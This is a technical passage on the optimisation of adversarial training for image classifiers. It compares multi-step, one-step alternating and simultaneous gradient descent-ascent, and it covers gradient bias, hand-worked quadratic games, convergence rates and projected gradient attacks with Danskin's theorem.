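# Alternating and simultaneous stochastic gradient methods for adversarial training, and when each needs unbiased gradients

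## What adversarial training minimises, and three ways to update

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to inputs that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, to make the model fail. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes adversarial examples as inputs that look almost identical to natural data but that a neural network misclassifies. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports results for an image classifier trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier correctly labelled 95.01% of held-out images, but 0.00% under an attack that adjusted each image in 20 small steps. A network of the same design, trained on attacked images, scored 87.25% on clean images and 45.84% under the same attack.

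Adversarial training minimises a maximised loss. The attacker chooses perturbations that raise the loss, and the trainer chooses weights that keep the raised loss low. One family of algorithms runs the attack for several steps before each weight update. The other, stochastic gradient descent-ascent (SGDA), updates weights and perturbations together. Adversarial training involves two functions, and a random gradient estimate can be unbiased, meaning right on average, for one but biased for the other. The common statement that both families depend on unbiased gradients is therefore incomplete unless it names the function.

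### The joint loss and the worst-case loss

The training set has n examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and ℓ(w, x, y) is the loss of a model with weights w on one example. The attacker may add to each input a perturbation δᵢ from an allowed set S. For images, S usually lets each pixel value change by at most ε. *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) uses ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) also requires every pixel of the perturbed image to stay between 0 and 1, so that it remains a valid image.

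The joint loss depends on the weights and on all the perturbations at once:

f(w, δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), where δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ).

The worst-case loss depends on the weights alone:

φ(w) = the maximum of f(w, δ) over all δ with every δᵢ in S.

Adversarial training tries to choose w to minimise φ, which is the outer problem. The inner problem is to find the worst δ for fixed w, which amounts to attacking a given network. Mądry and colleagues trace such formulations to Abraham Wald's work in statistics. They value this one because a small loss for every allowed perturbation guarantees that no allowed attack fools the model.

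The guarantee is about φ, which is hard to compute for a neural network. The inner problem is not concave, so an attack that uses gradient ascent may stop short of the maximum. The fast gradient sign method, the attack that needs the least computation, takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the sign of the input gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual stronger attack, takes several smaller steps and returns to the allowed set after each one. Either attack gives the training algorithm a particular δ at which it can evaluate f. Whether that value is informative about φ depends on how close δ comes to maximising f.

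One feature of the objective makes the problem much easier than it might have been. The definition of φ places a single maximum outside an average over the whole dataset, which seems to require attacking all n examples before every weight update. It does not. For any δ, each term ℓ(w, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) is at most its own maximum over S, so the average of the terms is at most the average of the separate maxima. The attacker can also reach that bound, by choosing each δᵢ to maximise its own term, since the choice for one example places no restriction on the choice for another. Hence

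φ(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ φᵢ(w), where φᵢ(w) is the maximum of ℓ(w, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over δᵢ in S.

Liang and colleagues write out this exchange and call the inner problem separable. An algorithm can therefore draw a few examples at random, attack only those, and still get an unbiased estimate of the worst-case loss. The same reasoning applies to a whole population of inputs if the attacker picks a function that assigns a perturbation to every possible example, as in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022). The exchange fails when one perturbation has to serve every example. If two examples have losses δ and −δ, with δ between −1 and 1, the separate maxima average 1, while any shared δ gives an average of 0.

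### Three update schemes

Here, g_w and g_δ are estimates of the joint loss's gradients with respect to the weights and the perturbation, a and b are the two step sizes, and P is the projection that returns a perturbation to the allowed set.

```
Multi-step alternating
    repeat K times:
        δ ← P(δ + b · g_δ(w, δ))
    w ← w − a · g_w(w, δ)

One-step alternating
    δ ← P(δ + b · g_δ(w, δ))
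    w ← w − a · g_w(w, δ)        (δ is already the new value)

Simultaneous (SGDA)
    p ← g_w(w, δ)
    q ← g_δ(w, δ)                (both at the old pair)
    w ← w − a · p
    δ ← P(δ + b · q)
```

Standard adversarial training takes several ascent steps on each example's perturbation before each weight update. In Wong and colleagues' version, the perturbation starts at zero or at a random point, and each step uses only the sign of the gradient. Sebbouh, Cuturi and Peyré (2021), in *Randomized Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent*, distinguish two ways of ending the inner loop. SGDmax continues until the perturbation is within a preset accuracy of the maximum, while Epoch SGDA takes a fixed number of steps. They add that practitioners rarely implement SGDmax because it has to ensure that the inner loop has come close to the maximum.

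The one-step alternating method also exists in the opposite order. Boţ and Böhm (2020), in *Alternating proximal-gradient steps for (stochastic) nonconvex-concave minimax problems*, update the weights first and then take the ascent step at the new weights, arguing that the second step can then use information from the first. Over a long run the order hardly matters, since both versions generate the same alternating sequence of half-steps. The difference between alternating and simultaneous updates is more important. *SGDA with shuffling* (2022) presents both methods in a single piece of pseudocode with an if-statement, and the branches differ only in whether the second gradient uses the old or the new value of the first variable.

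That symbol affects how much computation each weight update takes. The multi-step method evaluates K gradients in δ and one in w, or K + 1 in total, and the one-step alternating method evaluates two. The simultaneous method also evaluates two, but at the same pair (w, δ), so one backward pass is enough for both. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in a neural network, works backwards from the loss through the layers to get the weight gradients, and if it continues as far as the input it gives the perturbation gradient as well. Wong and colleagues note that a one-step attack followed by a weight update takes two backward passes, so an epoch of such training (one run through the data) takes as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training.

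Measured times roughly agree with the count. Shafahi and colleagues estimate that K-step training takes about K + 1 times as long as ordinary training, or about eight times as long for K = 7. On CIFAR-10, they list 5,418 minutes for 7-step training and 780 minutes for ordinary training, a factor of 6.9.

### What papers call them

Papers use "alternating" for both of the first two schemes. Gu and Guo (2021), in *An SDE Framework for Adversarial Training, with Convergence and Robustness Analysis*, call the multi-step method "alternating stochastic gradient descent". *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls* describes adversarial training as an "alternating best-response strategy", in which the attacker fully solves the inner problem and the trainer then fully refits the model. But in *Stabilizing Adversarial Nets With Prediction Methods* (2017), the "alternating stochastic gradient method" takes one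 step in each variable. Nan and Iyengar (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, also use the word to mean that players take turns, one step each.

Papers use "SGDA" for both simultaneous and alternating updates. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, present it as a simultaneous method, and both gradients in their pseudocode use the previous pair. Sebbouh and colleagues credit SGDA to that work, but their pseudocode takes the ascent step first and evaluates the weight gradient at the new perturbation, which is one-step alternating. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence Analysis of Randomized SGDA under NC-PŁ Condition for Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, describe both versions as SGDA on the same page. They evaluate the weight gradient at the old pair in the text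 and at the new perturbation in the pseudocode. Some papers avoid the ambiguity by naming the version. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Ascent and Consensus Optimization for Smooth Games* (2021) writes "stochastic (simultaneous) gradient descent-ascent", and *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) labels the two versions Sim-GDA and Alt-GDA.

"SGDA" can refer to different algorithms in different papers, so a convergence rate from one paper may not apply to the method in another. For two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in the interior of the strategy sets, Nan and Iyengar prove that the average of the alternating method's iterates converges at rate 1/T after T steps. Their numerical worst-case analysis suggests that the simultaneous method converges at only 1/√T. It is safer to identify the algorithm by checking the values at which each gradient is evaluated than by relying on the name.

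### Bias, variance and two targets

A stochastic gradient is a gradient computed on a randomly drawn example, or on a small batch, as an estimate of the gradient over all the data. If g is a stochastic gradient meant to estimate the gradient of a function h, its bias for h is E[g] − ∇h(w), where the average E is over the new random draw, given everything computed so far. Its variance is the mean squared distance of g from its own average. The mean squared error of g as an estimate of ∇h(w) is the squared length of the bias plus the variance. Averaging over M independent draws divides the variance by M but leaves the bias unchanged, so the average of many biased draws converges to the wrong gradient.

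Theorems about these methods nearly always assume that stochastic gradients are unbiased for the joint loss f(w, δ). Lin and colleagues assume that the average of the stochastic gradient equals ∇f(w, δ), with variance at most some constant σ². Boţ and Böhm assume the same at every fixed pair (w, δ). Unbiasedness is a mild assumption here because, for a fixed δ, the weight gradient from a uniformly random example averages to ∇_w f(w, δ) over the dataset, by the definition of f.

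But the trainer wants to minimise φ. For a weight update based on g, the bias that matters splits into two parts:

E[g] − ∇φ(w) = (E[g] − ∇_w f(w, δ)) + (∇_w f(w, δ) − ∇φ(w)).

The standard assumption sets the first bracket to zero but does not limit the second, which depends on how far the current perturbation δ is from the worst one. Under the conditions of Danskin's theorem, the second bracket is zero when δ is an exact maximiser. Otherwise, it can be large enough to reverse the direction of the update.

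For example, suppose a linear classifier has two weights, both currently equal to 1, and uses the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). Half of the dataset has x = (1, 0.1) with label +1, and the other half has x = (−1, −0.1) with label −1. The attacker may shift each coordinate by up to 0.2. At δ = 0, the gradient in the second weight is about −0.025 on every example, so a descent step raises that weight. This is sensible without an attack because the second feature points weakly towards the correct label. The worst attack shifts both coordinates against the label by 0.2, so the second feature's contribution changes from 0.1 in favour of the correct label to 0.1 against it. The gradient in the second weight becomes about +0.033, and descent on the worst-case loss φ lowers that weight. A single random example therefore estimates the joint gradient at δ = 0 with no bias or variance, but the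 resulting step still moves the second weight in the wrong direction for φ.

Lin and colleagues name this as the main difficulty in analysing SGDA. They can treat a multi-step method as approximate gradient descent on φ because its inner loop brings δ near the maximiser before each weight update. A single ascent step per weight update doesn't guarantee that. In a later paper, *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (2024), Lin, Jin and Jordan concede that the weight gradient at such a point may not "approximate a descent direction well". They therefore make the weights move much more slowly than the perturbation, so that the ascent steps can keep up and the second bracket stays small on average over the run, even if it is large at particular steps. The two families thus rely on the same unbiasedness assumption for f but get from f to φ in different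 ways.

### Where the errors come from

Random sampling of data is the most familiar source of error in the gradient estimates, and it is mostly harmless because independent draws add variance but no bias. However, real training loops usually shuffle the dataset and run through it without repeats, so the estimates are not strictly unbiased given the earlier batches. Near the end of a pass, few examples remain, and the earlier batches completely determine the last one. *SGDA with shuffling* uses this scheme in its pseudocode and finds that shuffling makes convergence faster, so these methods evidently do not need exactly unbiased gradients at every step.

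An unfinished attack leaves the second bracket of the decomposition nonzero. This biases the gradient as an estimate of φ's gradient, but not as an estimate of f's, and a larger batch doesn't reduce the bias. Liang and colleagues warn that a poor inner solution can make the weight update misleading, but observe that in practice people still limit the attack to a small number of steps.

A less obvious error arises when the algorithm fits a perturbation to some data and then reuses the same data for the weight gradient. Suppose the attacker controls one number v that all the data share, and the loss on a random draw z is z·w·v, where z is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The joint loss is then w·v, and its gradient in w is v. The algorithm starts at w = 1, v = 0 and takes an ascent step of size 0.1 in v. If z = 2, the step moves v to 0.2, so the true weight gradient is 0.2, but the reused draw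 gives 0.4. If z = 0, v stays at 0 and both gradients are zero. The reused draw therefore gives an average gradient of 0.2, while the true average is 0.1. Using a fresh draw for the weight update removes the error.

This affects how the three schemes should sample. Sebbouh and colleagues draw a new sample before the weight step. The SGDA pseudocode of Liu and colleagues uses one sample for both steps. Their assumption that gradients are unbiased at any fixed pair does not cover this, because the new perturbation depends on the sample. Their theorems are unaffected, since they concern a randomised method that updates only one variable per draw. The simultaneous method can safely use one sample for both gradients, because it evaluates them at the old pair, which was fixed before the draw.

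In ordinary adversarial training the reuse is harmless for a different reason. Each perturbation belongs to a single example, so the formula for φᵢ requires fitting δᵢ to example i and then computing the weight gradient on the same example. The attacker's gradient has no sampling noise, because the loss on example i is the only part of f that depends on δᵢ. The attacker's gradients therefore meet any requirement that they be unbiased, as long as the algorithm can compute them.

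Gu and Guo state an objective with one perturbation per example, but their pseudocode computes a single perturbation from the batch's averaged gradient and applies it to every example in the batch. Their expansion of the expected weight step for small step sizes has a term divided by the batch size. The update is therefore not an unbiased estimate of the gradient of any fixed function, because such an estimate has the same average at every batch size.

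Finally, some gradients are inexact even for the data being used. An attacker who can query a model but not inspect it must estimate gradients from the model's outputs (a zeroth-order method). A trainer may clip gradients, shrinking any that exceed a threshold, to guard against extreme values. Clipping biases the estimate whenever the large values do not cancel. For example, a gradient that is 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise averages 1, but after clipping at 1 it averages 0.1. *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (Zeng, Lei and Ying, 2026) remarks that analyses usually assume unbiasedness because it simplifies the proofs, while practitioners accept bias to gain robustness or to reduce communication or computation.

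Their own definition measures bias relative to a surrogate loss that the analyst can choose, and the surrogate for the weights can differ from the one for the adversary. A zeroth-order gradient estimate is biased for the original loss but can be unbiased for a smoothed version of it. The analyst must then also control the gap between the smoothed loss and the original.

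## Two small games worked by hand

The three update schemes behave differently even when the model has a single weight and the attacker controls a single number. Each scheme updates the weight x to lower f(x, y) and the perturbation y to raise it. If f is quadratic, both gradients are linear, so one iteration of any scheme multiplies the pair (x, y) by a fixed 2 × 2 matrix. In the long run, the distance to the solution shrinks or grows per iteration by a factor equal to the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. The method converges if this factor is below 1 and diverges if it is above 1.

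In both games below, y can take any value, so there is no projection. Both players use step size 0.5. The alternating method updates x first, as in Boţ and Böhm.

### The bilinear game f = xy

The gradient in x is y, and the gradient in y is x. Both vanish only at (0, 0), which is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by moving alone. The simultaneous method computes

x′ = x − 0.5y, y′ = y + 0.5x.

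Squaring x′ and y′ and adding the results cancels the cross terms and leaves x′² + y′² = 1.25(x² + y²). The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √1.25, about 1.118, at every iteration. From (1, 0) the iterates spiral outwards through (1, 0.5), (0.75, 1) and (0.25, 1.375), and after 20 iterations the distance is 9.3 times its starting value.

A smaller step h only slows the spiral, since the factor √(1 + h²) is above 1 for every h. Changing the steps over time doesn't help either. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) gives a short proof using the determinant of the update matrix, the factor by which one iteration scales areas in the (x, y) plane. With steps α and β the determinant is 1 + αβ. If neither step is negative, no iteration shrinks areas, so the method cannot bring a whole region of starting points to the equilibrium.

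The alternating method uses the new x in the second line:

x′ = x − 0.5y, y′ = y + 0.5x′ = 0.5x + 0.75y.

This matrix has determinant 1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 and a pair of complex eigenvalues, both of absolute value 1. The method neither converges nor diverges. Substitution shows that x² + y² − 0.5xy keeps the same value at every iteration, so the iterates stay on an ellipse. If they start at (1, 0), their distance from the equilibrium always stays between 0.89 and 1.15.

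Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, state both facts for the general bilinear game xᵀBy. The simultaneous method diverges at every constant step size, while the alternating method stays bounded for steps up to 2/σ, where σ is the largest singular value of B. (Their theorem includes the endpoint, but for f = xy and a step of exactly 2 the iterates from (1, 0) are (1, 2), (−3, −4), (5, 6) and so on, which is not bounded. Below 2 there is no such problem.)

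The average of the alternating iterates converges, although the iterates themselves do not. Each update of x subtracts 0.5y, so after T iterations the sum of the y values used is (x₀ − x_T)/0.5. Because x_T stays bounded, the average of y goes to 0 in proportion to 1/T, and the same argument works for x. The identity also holds for the simultaneous method, but x_T grows exponentially, so the average diverges.

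### A game with a worst-case loss to minimise

The bilinear game is a poor model of adversarial training in one respect. With y unrestricted, the worst-case loss is infinite unless x = 0, so it has no useful gradient. Boţ and Böhm offer a game without this defect:

f(x, y) = −x²/4 + xy − y²/2.

For fixed x, f is strongly concave in y, and the worst perturbation is y = x. Substituting it gives the worst-case loss φ(x) = x²/4, which is smallest at x = 0. For fixed y, f also curves downwards in x, so a trainer who ignored the attacker's response would push x towards infinity. The point (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium, because moving x away from 0 lowers f while y stays at 0. It is a solution only in the sense that x = 0 minimises φ, which is what matters for adversarial training.

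The gradient of f in x is −x/2 + y, and the gradient of φ is x/2. They differ by y − x, the gap between the current perturbation and the worst-case one. Boţ and Böhm start at (1, −0.4), where the gap is −1.4. There the gradient of f in x is −0.9 and the gradient of φ is +0.5, so a descent step with the exact gradient of the joint loss moves x from 1 to 1.45, away from the solution.

Both one-step methods recover from this bad start. The simultaneous method computes

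x′ = 1.25x − 0.5y, y′ = 0.5x + 0.5y,

with determinant 0.625 + 0.25 = 0.875. The eigenvalues are complex, and in that case their common absolute value is the square root of the determinant, here about 0.935. The alternating method computes

x′ = 1.25x − 0.5y, y′ = 0.5y + 0.5x′ = 0.625x + 0.25y,

with determinant 0.3125 + 0.3125 = 0.625. Again the eigenvalues are complex, and the factor is √0.625, about 0.791. These are long-run factors, and the first few iterations can still go the wrong way. The simultaneous method takes x up to 1.66 before turning back, and the alternating method takes it up to 1.55.

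In both games, simultaneous updates give a determinant larger than alternating updates do by 0.25, the product of the step sizes. The determinants are 1.25 and 1 in the bilinear game, and 0.875 and 0.625 here. The extra term comes from the interaction xy, because each player responds to the other's old position. Using the new x in the second update cancels this term exactly.

A multi-step method nearly removes the gap y − x before it moves x. Each ascent step of 0.5 halves the gap, so ten steps divide it by 1,024, and the x update is very nearly x′ = 0.75x. From Boţ and Böhm's starting point, the first iteration moves x from 1 to about 0.75. The factor per iteration is better than for either one-step method, but each iteration takes eleven gradients. The table counts a gradient with respect to one player as one gradient. It also includes the extra-gradient method, which Boţ and Böhm also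 plot. That method takes a trial simultaneous step, then returns to the old pair and steps again using the gradients from the trial point.

| Method | Factor per iteration | Gradients per iteration | Factor per gradient | Gradients for a 1,000-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.935 | 2 | 0.967 | 207 |
| One-step alternating | 0.791 | 2 | 0.889 | 59 |
| Two ascent steps, one descent step | 0.625 | 3 | 0.855 | 44 |
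| Ten ascent steps, one descent step | 0.750 | 11 | 0.974 | 264 |
| Extra-gradient | 0.820 | 4 | 0.952 | 139 |

Boţ and Böhm compare the alternating method with the simultaneous, extra-gradient and ten-ascent-step methods and find that the alternating method performs best. The hand calculation gives the same result. The alternating method still performs best if one counts backward passes. The simultaneous method gets both of its gradients from a single pass at each step, but it needs about 104 passes in total.

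However, the row for two ascent steps shows that two steps beat one in this game, so the comparison doesn't really count against multi-step methods in general. Ten steps lose because most of them refine a perturbation that is about to become out of date. The result also depends on the step sizes. With an ascent step size of 1, a single step lands exactly on y = x, and a descent step size of 2 then takes x to 0 at once. Boţ and Böhm partly address this with a grid search over both step sizes, in which the alternating method converged for many combinations and consistently needed fewer gradients than its competitors.

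### Adding noise and a constant error

Now suppose that every gradient in the second game has added noise with mean zero given everything computed so far. Because the updates are linear, the average of (x, y) follows the same recursion as in the noise-free game. The average therefore still goes to (0, 0), shrinking by the factors already calculated. This argument works only for linear gradients, because in a game that is not quadratic, the average of the gradients across noisy paths is generally not the gradient at the average point.

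Individual runs keep fluctuating around 0. If the noise in each gradient is independent with standard deviation s, we can find the long-run standard deviation of x by solving for the variance that one iteration leaves unchanged. It is about 2.17s for the simultaneous method and 1.26s for the alternating one. With ten ascent steps it is about 0.87s. When a method contracts faster, the effect of old noise decays faster, so at equal step sizes its runs end up closer to the solution.

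Unbiased noise does more damage in the bilinear game because the alternating method has no contraction to damp it, so the noise accumulates. The expected value of x² + y² − 0.5xy, which was constant without noise, now rises by 0.5s² per iteration, and the iterates drift away like a random walk. Their running average still converges, but its typical error falls as 1/√T rather than 1/T. Unbiased gradients are therefore not enough to keep the iterates bounded, let alone make them converge.

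A constant error has a different effect. Let the trainer's gradient in the second game be wrong by b at every step, so that the algorithm uses −x/2 + y + b. A fixed point is a pair at which neither player moves, which here requires

y = x and −x/2 + y + b = 0, hence x = −2b.

If the attacker's gradient is wrong by b instead, the conditions become y = x + b and −x/2 + y = 0. The solution is again x = −2b, but y is now −b. Neither pair of conditions depends on the step sizes or the update order, so all three schemes end at the same wrong point, each as fast as it would have reached the right one. Taking ten ascent steps doesn't correct an error in the attacker's gradient, because ascent with that error converges to x + b rather than to x.

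At x = −2b the gradient of the worst-case loss is −b. Its size, |b|, is the bias floor in this game, and more iterations, smaller steps or larger batches do not lower it. The gap y − x, which was as large as 1.4 at the start, also biases the trainer's gradient as an estimate of φ's gradient. But the gap shrinks as the method converges, so with correct gradients it delays the one-step methods without changing where they end.

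The fixed point arises because the gradients are unbiased for a different loss from the intended one. Gradients with a constant error b in the attacker's part are exact for the joint loss f(x, y) + by, whose worst-case loss is x²/4 + bx + b²/2. If the error is in the trainer's part instead, they are exact for f(x, y) + bx, whose worst-case loss is x²/4 + bx. Both worst-case losses have their minimum at x = −2b, so the algorithm solves the altered problem instead of the one the trainer intended.

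### Strongly convex, strongly concave games

For larger games, the most complete theory concerns functions that are strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, with curvature at least μ in each variable and gradients that change at a rate of at most L. The condition number is κ = L/μ. Zhang and colleagues prove that, close to the solution, the number of iterations needed is proportional to κ² for the simultaneous method and to κ for the alternating method. No method in the broad class they consider can improve on κ by more than a constant factor.

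A third quadratic game shows where the square comes from:

f(x, y) = μx²/2 + xy − μy²/2, with μ = 0.01, so that κ = 100.

With step h, the simultaneous method multiplies the squared distance by (1 − hμ)² + h² at each iteration. The h² term comes from the outward spiral of the bilinear game, and the curvature μ has to overcome it. The best h is therefore only about μ, and it multiplies the distance by 1/√(1 + μ²), or roughly 1 − μ²/2, per iteration. The alternating method has no h² term, and it multiplies the distance by 1 − hμ as long as the eigenvalues are complex. This allows h = 0.5, which gives a factor of 0.995 when μ = 0.01. Reducing the distance 1,000-fold then takes about 1,380 iterations, compared with about 138,000 for the simultaneous method at its best step size.

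Zhang and colleagues' general result is local. It describes the rate near the solution, where any smooth game looks quadratic, and says nothing about how long the method takes to get there. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, prove rates that hold from any starting point. They use separate condition numbers κx and κy for the two players and a third, κxy, for the strength of the interaction between them. Leaving out a logarithmic factor for the desired accuracy, the iteration counts are of order

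simultaneous: κx + κy + κxy²
alternating: κx + κy + κxy(√κx + √κy).

When the interaction is weak, κx and κy dominate both expressions and the update order hardly matters. When all three numbers equal κ, the iteration counts become κ² for the simultaneous method and κ^1.5 for the alternating one. Lee and colleagues also construct a six-dimensional function on which the simultaneous method needs at least its stated number of iterations, whatever constant step sizes it uses. The alternating method is therefore faster in the worst case, not just easier to bound.

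In one configuration of their experiments on quadratic games with 100 variables per player (μ = 0.01, L = 1), the simultaneous method took an average of 104,220.5 gradients and the alternating method took 567.6.

It is less clear whether the alternating method needs κ^1.5 iterations from a distant start or the proof is loose. Lee and colleagues searched numerically for worst cases and estimated about κ^1.4, but they note that such a search may overestimate the count for minimax problems. They conjecture that some non-quadratic function forces the method to take more than order κ iterations.

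Both sets of theorems assume exact gradients, constant step sizes and unrestricted variables, so neither covers stochastic gradients. Lee and colleagues also require the function to be twice differentiable. The evidence with noise is experimental and comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Zhang and colleagues found that alternating updates trained these networks in fewer iterations than simultaneous ones. Lee and colleagues, using the Adam optimiser on CIFAR-10, report an image-quality score (lower is better) of 24.2 for alternating updates and 45.0 for simultaneous ones. These results suggest that alternating updates keep their advantage under sampling noise, but they don't establish a convergence rate.

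The theorems also do not apply to Boţ and Böhm's game, because it is not convex in x. Boţ and Böhm's convergence theorem covers games of that type when the stochastic gradients are unbiased, but it gives the alternating method no better rate than the simultaneous one.

An earlier paper, *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2020), does prove a result for alternating updates with noise. It assumes gradients of bounded variance and a two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires each player's squared gradient to be at least proportional to what that player could still gain. Strongly convex, strongly concave games satisfy this condition, as do some others. Without noise, the theorem guarantees that the error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. However, the paper notes that the rate's dependence on κ may be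 worse than the κ² known for simultaneous updates in the strongly convex, strongly concave case, so the result does not extend the speed-up to noisy gradients.

### Bilinear games with limits, and momentum

Bilinear games have no curvature, so κ is infinite and the results above don't help. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues study the case in which both players choose from bounded sets, such as the probabilities of playing each move in a matrix game. The bounds keep the simultaneous method from diverging to infinity, and its average iterate is known to converge at rate 1/√T.

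Their 1/T rate for alternating updates bounds the duality gap of the average iterate, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to the best reply. The proof needs a small constant step and an interior equilibrium, in which both players use every move with positive probability. For other bilinear games they prove the same rate only locally, but with a step size that doesn't depend on the game. The numerical comparison with the simultaneous method covers runs of 5 to 50 iterations, so it is only suggestive about longer runs. All of these results assume exact gradients.

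Adding momentum can make the iterates themselves converge, rather than their average. A momentum term adds β times the previous move to the current one. In ordinary minimisation β is positive and speeds up progress, but in the bilinear game a positive β reinforces the rotation, so a negative β is needed to damp it. With β = −0.5 and the same step of 0.5, the largest eigenvalue of the alternating method on f = xy has absolute value about 0.963, so the iterates spiral inward. The simultaneous method still diverges for every β.

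Feng, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games*, extend this analysis beyond bilinear games by approximating each algorithm with a differential equation that is accurate when steps are small. They find that near an equilibrium where the players' interaction outweighs their individual curvature, lower values of β, including negative ones, allow convergence over a wider range of step sizes. Positive momentum can still give the fastest convergence if the steps are small. They also identify conditions under which alternating updates converge faster than simultaneous ones.

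The analysis uses exact gradients, and its convergence rates are for the differential equations, which approximate the algorithms over a finite time. It also assumes that the solution is a local Nash equilibrium, which is not true of Boţ and Böhm's game.

Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026), in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, analyze the algorithm directly and prove convergence from any starting point. For alternating updates with β = −1/2 and a step of 1/(5L), they show that the squared gradient, averaged over the run, falls as 1/T in every smooth convex-concave game, including the bilinear one. In strongly convex, strongly concave games, the number of iterations grows in proportion to κ. The earlier lower bound of κ^1.5 for negative momentum applies only to simultaneous updates. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, and it does not settle Lee and colleagues' conjecture,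 which concerns alternating updates without momentum.

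## Projected gradient attacks and the gradient of the worst-case loss

In Boţ and Böhm's game, each x has exactly one worst perturbation, given by the formula y = x. Attacks on neural networks have no such formula, and many perturbations of one image can raise the loss by about the same amount. Adversarial training still computes the weight gradient at whatever perturbation the attack returns and uses it as the gradient of the worst-case loss φ. Whether this is correct depends on how good the attack is and how many worst perturbations there are.

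### The training procedure

Most later work starts from the procedure of Mądry and colleagues. One weight update has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples at random.
2. Start each example's perturbation at a random point of the allowed set.
3. Repeat K times: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed input, move every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, and project the result back onto the allowed set.
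4. Treat the perturbed inputs as ordinary training data, average their weight gradients, and take a descent step.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used K = 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran the attack from only one starting point per example because each example gets a new random start every epoch.

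Their 2017 results for the larger of two CIFAR-10 networks show why they preferred several small steps to one large one. The table gives the percentage of test images the network classified correctly.

| Trained on | Clean | One-step attack | 7-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| One-step attacks | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7-step attacks | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

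The network trained on one-step attacks classified images altered by those attacks more accurately than clean ones, but it misclassified every image altered by a 7-step attack. Mądry and colleagues explain that one-step attacks produce a very restricted set of perturbations, which the network can overfit. On MNIST, the network trained on 40-step attacks classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack in their tests, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

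They also examined how hard the inner problem is. For each of several test images, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find much higher losses, although they could not rule out isolated higher peaks. The perturbations were far apart, at distances typical of random points in the allowed set. Volkan Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, show the same pattern. This pattern is favorable when the goal is only to find a high loss, but it casts doubt on the idea that each image has a single worst perturbation.

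### Danskin's theorem

Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, describes how a maximum changes when the function inside it changes. Applied to φᵢ, the worst-case loss on example i, the theorem requires that

- S is compact (for a set of image perturbations, closed and bounded),
- ℓ is differentiable in w for every δ in S, and
- the gradient ∇_w ℓ is continuous in w and δ together.

Let S*(w) be the set of all maximisers at w. Then φᵢ has a slope in every direction d, and the slope is

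φᵢ′(w; d) = the maximum of d · ∇_w ℓ(w, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) over δ in S*(w).

This slope is one-sided, since it describes only small steps forward along d. If S*(w) contains a single perturbation δ*, then φᵢ is differentiable at w and its gradient is ∇_w ℓ(w, xᵢ + δ*, yᵢ).

The formula has no term for the attacker's response, although the worst perturbation usually moves when w does. Because δ* is already a maximiser, a small movement of the perturbation changes the loss only to second order. In Boţ and Böhm's game, for instance, the trainer's gradient differs from the gradient of φ only by y − x, which is zero at the worst perturbation.

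Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, violate the differentiability condition. Mądry and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the problem points have measure zero. Liang and colleagues cite a generalisation of the theorem to non-smooth losses. It gives an element of the subdifferential, the set of generalised gradients at a kink, but only if the attack finds a true maximiser. They warn that the gradient at a point that is not a maximiser can be zero, which stalls training. For example, if the loss is wδ with δ between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is |w|, but an attack that returns δ = 0 gives a weight gradient of zero at every w.

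### When the weight gradient is unbiased

Suppose the trainer draws example i uniformly from the n training examples, attacks it and computes g = ∇_w ℓ(w, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ). If the attack is exact and the maximiser is unique, Danskin's theorem gives g = ∇φᵢ(w). Because φ is the average of the φᵢ, taking the average over the random draw gives

E[g] = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇φᵢ(w) = ∇φ(w).

So g is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the worst-case loss if the attack is exact, the maximiser is unique and the example is drawn uniformly. The random starting point then doesn't affect g, because every exact attack ends at the same δ*.

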